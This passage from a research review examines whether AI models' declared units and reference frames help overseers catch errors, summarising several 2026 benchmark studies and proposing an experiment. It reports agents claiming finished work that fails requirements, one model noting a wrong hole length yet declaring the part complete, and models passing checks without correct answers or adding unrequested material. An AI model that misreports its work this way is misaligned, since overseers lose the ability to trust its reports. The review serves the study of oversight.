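A rule should also be able to return "cannot tell", as Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker does. A rule limited to "true" and "false" would accept more errors or reject more good work.

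Reviewers have limited time, so the number of checks matters too. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses reviews made up of small checks, such as comparing single entries in a conference schedule with the booking records. More checks make a false claim less likely to get through, but each one also gives the reviewer another chance to reject a true claim by mistake.

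Suppose a survey file contains 100 points and a reviewer picks ten at random. If one point has a typing error, the reviewer has a 10% chance of picking it. If the whole file uses the wrong datum, the first point is enough to reveal the error, provided that the reviewer knows its true height. Suppose also that the reviewer wrongly fails a sound point 2% of the time, and rejects the file after any failure. Ten checks then reject

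1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

of sound files, while a single check rejects 2%. A frame error usually affects many values at once, so a few well-chosen control points can expose it without a long review.

### Showing a declaration without steering the reviewer

The simplest protection against a wrong declaration is to hide the declaration from the reviewer at first. The reviewer reads the source and writes down the unit or datum, and a program then compares this with the model's declaration. How well this works depends on the reviewer's accuracy. Of the 1,000 variables from before, 100 have a wrong declared unit. Reviewers who are right 51% of the time, as in Ore and colleagues' experiment, would disagree with at least 51 of the wrong declarations but also with 441 of the right ones. Reviewers who are right 95% of the time would disagree with at least 95 of the wrong declarations and 45 of the right ones.

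This method therefore suits specialists, and only for a few important fields. Working out all seven fields of the survey schema would take about 16 minutes, at 136 seconds per field.

When reviewers need help, the client can show them evidence instead of a conclusion. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind with people who checked whether sentences written by the AI model Gemini were accurate. An AI assistant searched the web for evidence about each sentence, and the researchers varied how much of its work people could see. People relied too heavily on the assistant when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. When they saw only search results and quotations, they did better if the assistant was right and no worse if it was wrong. This was true even for the sentences the assistant was least sure about.

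For a height, the reviewer would first see the passage the model quoted as evidence of the datum, or a note that it found none, and only then the datum the model chose. The quotation has to come from the source itself. A program can easily check that the words appear there, which would catch a passage the model invented but not a misleading one it picked.

The best display may change over time. As Jain and colleagues' participants gained practice, even search results and quotations stopped helping them, and displays that included the assistant's conclusions made them less accurate. A client could monitor this by occasionally planting a wrong datum or unit in a file and recording whether the reviewer catches it. The share caught would also be a direct estimate of r, the share of detectable errors that overseers find and act on.

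## Experiments that check AI artifacts against explicit contracts

Most of the evidence so far tests one premise at a time, but five studies from 2026 come closer to testing the whole argument. In each, AI models did technical work, a program or an expert compared the results with stated requirements, and the researchers counted the errors. The studies differ in who stated the requirements. If the benchmark supplies a correct contract, for example, the experiment cannot test the third premise, that the model's own declaration is true.

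### Map analysis with supplied contracts

In *GeoContra*, Xiao, Xiao and Zhang (2026) gave AI models 7,079 map-analysis tasks covering 15 areas in and around Boston. The most common type of task is to count features of one kind within a set distance of another. Other tasks include finding the walking time to the nearest hospital and averaging a map layer over a district.

A program wrote the contract for each task from a template. Each contract lists the input files with their coordinate systems, the output columns, the methods the code should use and the shortcuts it must avoid. For a task that counts features within a distance, the contract requires a projected coordinate system, one output row for each starting feature and no negative counts. For a walking-time task, it requires minutes along the street network and forbids straight-line distances.

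GeoContra checks a model's code in three steps:

1. It reads the code for known mistakes, such as measuring a distance while the coordinates are still in degrees.
2. It runs the code and inspects the output for missing columns, negative times and ratios outside 0 to 1.
3. It looks for the operation that the task calls for, such as a shortest-path search.

If a check fails, the model receives a description of the problem and tries again, up to a fixed number of rounds. Xiao and colleagues compared this with a baseline in which the model got the request, a description of the data and the required columns, but no rules and no second try. The data descriptions include coordinate systems, so the baseline models apparently received the frame of their inputs too.

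| Model and setting | Code ran | Ran and passed every check | Ran but failed a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4, baseline | 90.9% | 47.6% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4, GeoContra | 98.2% | 77.5% | 20.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5, baseline | 94.7% | 57.7% | 37.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5, GeoContra | 97.6% | 81.5% | 16.1% |

Anyone who checks only whether the code runs would miss the errors in the last column. One baseline program ran without raising an error but reported negative travel times to hospitals in Watertown.

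Eleven open-weight models also improved, from an average of 18.3% to 44.9% on 300 tasks each. Much of this gain came from more code running at all, which has little to do with reference frames. The share that ran rose from 33.3%, with Qwen2.5-32B at only 1%, to 61.7%.

GeoContra adds the rules and the repair rounds together, and Xiao and colleagues report no test that separates their effects, but their averages allow a rough estimate. DeepSeek-V4 used an average of 0.528 repair rounds per task, and 22.5% of its tasks still failed at the end. At least one task had two rounds, so the limit was two or higher. If every failed task was retried up to the limit, those tasks account for at least 0.225 × 2 = 0.45 of the 0.528 rounds. Each rescued task needed at least one round, so the remaining 0.078 could have rescued at most 7.8% of tasks. At least 69.7% therefore passed on the first attempt, compared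 with 47.6% for the baseline. By the same calculation, at least half of Kimi-K2.5's gain came from better first attempts. The estimate would be weaker if the system sometimes stopped early, which its design allows.

If the estimate is right, the contract helped mainly by preventing errors, rather than by helping to detect and repair them. In Song and colleagues' MOOSE experiments, contracts that models wrote for themselves had no clear preventive effect, probably because only a supplied contract gives the model new information, such as which shortcuts to avoid.

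In this study, "correct" means that no check failed. The same checks guided the repairs, so a model could learn to pass them without getting the right answer. For example, if the coordinate check requires only a projected coordinate system, it would accept Web Mercator, which makes buffers in Boston too small. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that they do not compare every output with a reference solution.

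### Coordinate systems in practitioners' tasks

*GISAgentBench* (Pothuri, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this circularity by comparing each finished file with a reference file. Its 349 tasks adapt questions from GIS Stack Exchange, a forum for users of mapping software, to new data so that a model could not have seen the answers. Experts labelled the traps in each task, marking 244 tasks for mismatched coordinate systems and 47 for mismatched units.

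The contract for each task specifies the output file, its columns, its coordinate system and the tolerances, so the client fixes the frame of the output and the agent has to convert the inputs to it. Six models attempted every task with the same 128 mapping operations. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed the most tasks, at 32.7%, and the average was 23.8%.

The average success rate was 22.0% on tasks with a coordinate trap, which implies about 28% on the other 105 tasks. This gap does not show that coordinate errors caused the failures, because some tasks contain several traps, and tasks with faulty or overlapping shapes had the lowest success rate, at 15.2%.

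Pothuri and colleagues also labelled the causes of 1,381 wrong runs and recorded a coordinate problem in only 38 (2.8%). Agents much more often left out a necessary operation (28.3%) or did the operations in the wrong order (18.4%). The true share of coordinate errors is probably higher. In another 14.1% of wrong runs, the agent did every necessary operation in a valid order, and the list of operation names showed no cause. Converting to the wrong coordinate system has the same operation name as converting to the right one, so some of these runs could have failed because of coordinate errors.

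Even so, a perfect check of coordinate systems would probably leave most of the failures in place.

The model Claude Fable 5 produced the reference solutions, and three experts then traced them by hand. They found defects that automated checks could not detect, including a slope calculated from an elevation map with no projection. Horizontal distances on such a map are in degrees, while heights are normally in metres, so dividing height by distance does not give a slope.

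### Solid models and claims of completion

An agent can still call a wrong part finished when the frame is fixed in advance. In *Done Is Not Correct*, Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy (2026) had four models write code for 13 mechanical parts, including a washer, a stepped shaft and an L-shaped bracket. Each model tried each part three times, giving 156 attempts per condition. The researchers wrote 122 requirements for the parts, and a program measured each solid against them. An attempt counted as a silent error if the solid was valid and the agent said it was done, but at least one requirement failed.

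In one condition the agent had a single attempt and saw no measurements. In two others it could revise its code after seeing measurements of its part's size, volume and holes. The measurements came without the target values, so the agent itself had to compare them with the specification. These two conditions differed only in whether the agent had to see measurements of its final part before claiming completion.

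| Condition | Silent errors | Completion claims that were right | Correct parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 22 of 156 | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| Measurements, no rule | 14 of 156 | 67.6% | 64.1% |
| Measurements, with the rule | 5 of 156 | 96.0% | 77.6% |

The drop from 22 to 5 is clear, but the drop from 14 to 5 is less certain (p = 0.056). With the rule, silent errors fell from 6 to 1 for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 4 to 0 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 4 to 2 for DeepSeek-V3.2, but rose from 0 to 2 for Qwen3.7-Max. The Sonnet and Qwen runs without the rule also took place three months after the runs with it. The evidence that the rule made completion claims more accurate is much stronger.

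Measurements did not help when the agent failed to act on them. DeepSeek-V3.2 made a bushing with a central hole 15 mm long instead of the required 30 mm. The measurements showed the error, and the model mentioned it in its last reply but still claimed the part was complete. Similarly, some models given Yang and Wang's mechanics problems identified a flaw but reported the problem as solved.

The prompt told every model to work in millimetres, with the main axis pointing along +Z, so the experiment does not compare declared frames with undeclared ones. Another condition came closer to that comparison by having one model act as planner, coder and checker. Each role ended its turn with a list of the part's main dimensions in millimetres, and Rodrigues and colleagues scored how much the lists disagreed, from 0 for full agreement to 1 for none. Two values counted as agreeing if they were within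 2% of each other.

The average disagreement in declared dimensions was 0.105 when the part was correct and 0.518 when the agents never produced a valid solid. In the seven cases where the solid was valid but wrong, it was 0.107, almost the same as for correct parts. Comparing the dimensions therefore did not identify the errors an overseer would most need help with. Seven cases are few, but one would expect this result when the same model plays every role and makes the same mistake in each.

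### A bracket 40 or 48 mm deep

Silent errors in this study came most often from an ambiguous specification. The L-shaped bracket has a base of 60 × 40 mm and an upright wall 8 mm thick. The bracket is 40 mm deep if the wall stands on the base, but 48 mm deep if the wall stands behind it.

The grading program accepted only 40 mm, because engineers usually give the overall lengths of such brackets. A mechanical engineer who co-wrote the paper scored 81 parts without seeing the program's results and read the depth as 48 mm. The engineer and the program disagreed on 14 parts, 10 of them brackets.

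The bracket accounts for 13 of the 31 silent errors across the three main conditions (a single attempt, measurements with the rule, and the three roles). Without the bracket, there were 16 silent errors in 144 single attempts and 2 in 144 attempts with the rule. The rule's benefit therefore doesn't depend on the bracket, although the overall error rates do.

The missing part of the frame is where the 40 mm starts and ends. Stating the unit would not have helped, since both readings are in millimetres. If an agent declared "overall depth 48 mm, including the wall", a client who wanted 40 mm could correct it before anyone cut metal. The agents did see the overall size in the measurements, but 48 mm would have looked right to an agent that took the 40 mm to exclude the wall.

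### Checking the dimensions a model declares

The system in *AI Buckingham* searches data for dimensionless numbers, such as the Reynolds number in fluid flow. Before the search starts, a model must read a description of the problem and declare each quantity's dimensions as a list of exponents. A second model, GPT-5 mini, compares this declaration with definitions from an independent library of 247 physical quantities and can send it back once for revision.

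Cheng, Zhang and He, who built the system, tested three models on ten problems, each worded two ways. They ran each model ten times on each version, for 200 trials per model.

| Model | Successful at first | Successful after revision | Gain | Failures corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 73 | 178 | 52.5 points | 105 of 127 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 164 | 194 | 15.0 points | 30 of 36 |
| GPT-5 mini | 193 | 197 | 2.0 points | 4 of 7 |

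The check corrected about 83% of failures for both GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, so GPT-4.1 mini gained less only because it had fewer failures to correct. GPT-5 mini had too few failures for a useful percentage.

One of the problems includes a quantity made by squaring a velocity and adding it up over a distance. Its dimensions are

(length/time)² × length = length³/time².

Some models left out the last factor of length. In another problem, GPT-5 mini misread η, which stood for electrical resistivity, as magnetic diffusivity, which has dimensions of length²/time. The declared exponents made the error visible, and the library's definition let the model correct it.

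A trial counted as a success only if the declaration matched the reference answer and passed the check, so some of the recorded failures were the checker's mistakes. In a problem about rough surfaces, the models assigned every dimension correctly at first, but six trials failed because the checker's corrections and citations were inconsistent. The test also had no condition in which models solved the problems without declaring dimensions, so it measures the value of checking a declaration and allowing a revision, but not the value of declaring dimensions in the first place.

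### Valid specifications for the wrong problem

Yang and Wang (2026), in *From Topology-Optimization Brief to Solver-Checked Release*, studied a harder case, in which the requirements come from a particular client and cannot be looked up in a library as the dimensions of resistivity can. In topology optimisation, a program decides where to put a limited amount of material inside a block to make a part as stiff as possible. An AI model turned an engineer's written brief into a specification with fixed fields for the units of length and force, the stiffness of the material, the supports, the loads and the regions to keep solid or empty. The format fixes the origin of the coordinates at the lowest corner of the block, and the model fills in the units.

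Before the program runs, thirteen rules check each specification for problems such as a support that touches nothing or a part that is free to slide away. Of the 50 briefs the researchers wrote, 40 were complete, seven lacked a necessary fact and three described impossible problems that the model should refuse. The table gives the results for GPT-6.1 Sol.

| What the model could do | Right outcomes | Wrong specifications delivered as finished |
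|---|---|---|
| Write the specification as text | 37 | 1 |
| Also correct an invalid format | 42 | 4 |
| Build and inspect it with tools | 44 | 6 |
| Also label the source of each value | 42 | 8 |
| Also ask about values it labelled as assumed | 47 | 3 |
| Use the tools and ask about anything | 50 | 0 |

With text alone, the model produced no valid specification in 12 of its 13 failures, which a program can easily detect. With tools, it failed only six times, but all six specifications were valid and passed every rule while describing the wrong problem. In five, the model guessed a missing fact because it could not ask, and in the sixth it added solid material that nobody requested.

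Yang and Wang tested the rules directly by planting faults in correct specifications. The rules caught 145 of 148 faults of the kinds they cover, but only 21 of 226 faults that changed what the engineer had asked for. The rules check the specification without comparing it to the engineer's brief, so they cannot detect a well-formed load that points the wrong way.

Labelling each value's source did not solve this, because the model marked something as assumed in all eight wrong specifications and in most of the right ones. Free-text notes were a little more selective. Among the 47 specifications made with tools and no labels, the notes mentioned an assumption in five of the six wrong ones and 19 of the 41 right ones. A reviewer who read only those 24 would have read about half the specifications and could have caught five of the six errors.

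A simple rule did better at leaving correct specifications alone. It flagged any position or force not traceable to a number in the brief. Across both AI models and all the main conditions, it flagged 12 of 32 incorrect specifications and 11 of 332 correct ones. Yang and Wang tried this rule only after seeing the results, so it needs testing on new briefs.

The study also contains a clear unit error. Claude Opus 5.5, the second model they tested, twice gave forces in kilonewtons and lengths in millimetres but left the material's stiffness in megapascals. A megapascal is one newton per square millimetre, so for a typical steel

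210,000 MPa = 210,000 N/mm² = 210 kN/mm².

Entering 210,000 instead of 210 makes the steel 1,000 times too stiff. In these problems, the best shape does not depend on stiffness, so the design would look right, but the program would predict a thousandth of the true bending.

The 13 rules missed both slips. A later check converted each stiffness to megapascals, which required the declared units, and flagged values far outside the range of real materials. It caught both slips and flagged none of that model's correct specifications, but it caught only 14 of 47 similar errors that Yang and Wang planted. In another run, Opus 5.5 made the same kind of slip in a stiffness that it had labelled as stated in the brief, so a reviewer who checked only the assumed values would have missed it.

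GPT-6.1 Sol made no errors once it could ask questions, but a program with access to the right answers replied to its questions. A real engineer might be unsure or give a vague reply. GPT-6.1 Sol also asked 59 questions, 45 of them about briefs that were already complete. Opus 5.5 asked only seven questions and delivered four wrong specifications. The two authors decided which specifications were right. Judging separately, they agreed on 33 of 41 disputed cases.

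### The experiment that is still missing

The table compares what each study changed and how it decided whether a result was right.

| Study | Who stated the frame | What changed between conditions | What counted as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoContra | The benchmark | Rules in the prompt and repair rounds | Passing the same rules |
| GISAgentBench | The benchmark | The model | Matching a reference file |
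| Solid models | The prompt | Measurements and when the agent could claim completion | Measured requirements |
| AI Buckingham | The model | A chance to revise | Reference dimensions and the checker's approval |
| Topology optimisation | The format and the model | Tools, labels and questions | The authors' reference specifications |

No published experiment appears to vary only whether the model declares its frame and then count the errors an overseer detects. Yang and Wang come closest by adding source labels to an otherwise similar set of tools, but nobody then used the labels to accept or reject a specification.

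A suitable experiment would need two parts. The first would measure whether declaring a frame changes the work. Models would do the same tasks under three instructions: declare the frame first, write a note of similar length about something else, or write nothing extra. The note would show whether any improvement came just from writing more before starting. A grader who could not see the declarations or notes would compare the artifacts with known answers. In the second part, researchers would examine the wrong artifacts and count how many of their declarations hid the error.

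The second part would measure whether reviewers detect frame errors. The researchers would plant these errors in finished artifacts and show reviewers the same artifact with different declarations. For example, a client might ask for the German height of the survey point in Bad Säckingen, and the artifact might give the Swiss height, 300.79 m.

| Version | Text beside 300.79 | How a reviewer could find the error |
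|---|---|---|
| No declaration | None | Look up the point's height |
| Accurate declaration | "Metres, LN02 (Swiss)" | Compare the system with the client's request |
| False declaration | "Metres, DHHN2016 (German)" | Look up the point's height |
| Unrelated note | "Rounded to the nearest centimetre" | Look up the point's height |

The false version matters because technical wording can be persuasive. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes an AI model that judged reviews of scientific papers. In 13 cases, the model accepted precise-sounding criticisms without checking whether the papers contained the alleged mistakes, and 10 of those cases involved criticisms written by AI. The unrelated note would show how much of a declaration's effect comes from sounding technical.

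About half the artifacts should be correct, so that the experiment also measures false alarms. Some of the others should contain errors unrelated to the frame, such as a missing ½ in a formula. Declaring the frame should do little to help reviewers catch these errors, so if they catch more of them too, they are probably just reading more carefully.

Each reviewer would see a task only once, in a randomly chosen version, without knowing how many errors to expect. Engineers and AI models should form separate groups. A rule checker should form a third, because a few simple rules caught planted defects in network records that AI verifiers had accepted. Reviewers should have to reject the artifact and name the error.

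All reviewers in a group should also get the same instructions. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), asking two AI models to verify the manuscripts they were reviewing raised their detection of 145 known errors from 12.1% to 22.2%. If only the prompt with a declaration told reviewers to check it, the instruction alone could produce an effect of that size.

The experiment would need many different tasks. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) reports that a result about planted defects in AI code review disappeared after a correction for clustering, which means that the observations came in groups of similar cases. Ten reviews of one drawing are similar because the drawing's error is either easy or hard to see. If N is the total number of reviews, m the number per task and ρ the correlation between reviews of the same task, they are worth about

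N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent reviews when estimating a detection rate. With ρ = 0.2, an invented value, 200 reviews spread over 20 tasks are worth about 71 independent ones, but 200 reviews spread over 100 tasks are worth about 167. The solid-model study shows the effect in practice. Its silent-error rate for single attempts was 14.1%, with a 95% interval of 9.5% to 20.4% if every attempt is independent. Allowing for the fact that the attempts came from only 13 parts widens the interval to between 5.8% and 24.4%.

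The two parts together would show whether a requirement to declare frames helps overall. Let D₀ be the share of errors that reviewers catch without a declaration, D_a the share with an accurate one and D_f the share with a false one that hides the error. If a fraction c of the declarations on faulty artifacts hide the error, reviewers catch

(1 − c)D_a + cD_f.

As long as accurate declarations lead to more detection than false ones, this is better than D₀ when

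c < (D_a − D₀) / (D_a − D_f).

Suppose reviewers catch 30% of errors without a declaration, 70% with an accurate one and 20% with a false one. Declarations raise the overall detection rate as long as fewer than 80% of them are false. If accurate declarations raise detection only to 40%, that threshold falls to 50%.

Researchers could start from two published datasets. Rodrigues and colleagues have published every solid-model attempt with its measurements and verdict, and Yang and Wang have published their 50 briefs with reference specifications. Both sets contain incorrect artifacts that models presented as finished. Neither was designed around frame errors, so a team would still need to plant most of those and write the declarations.
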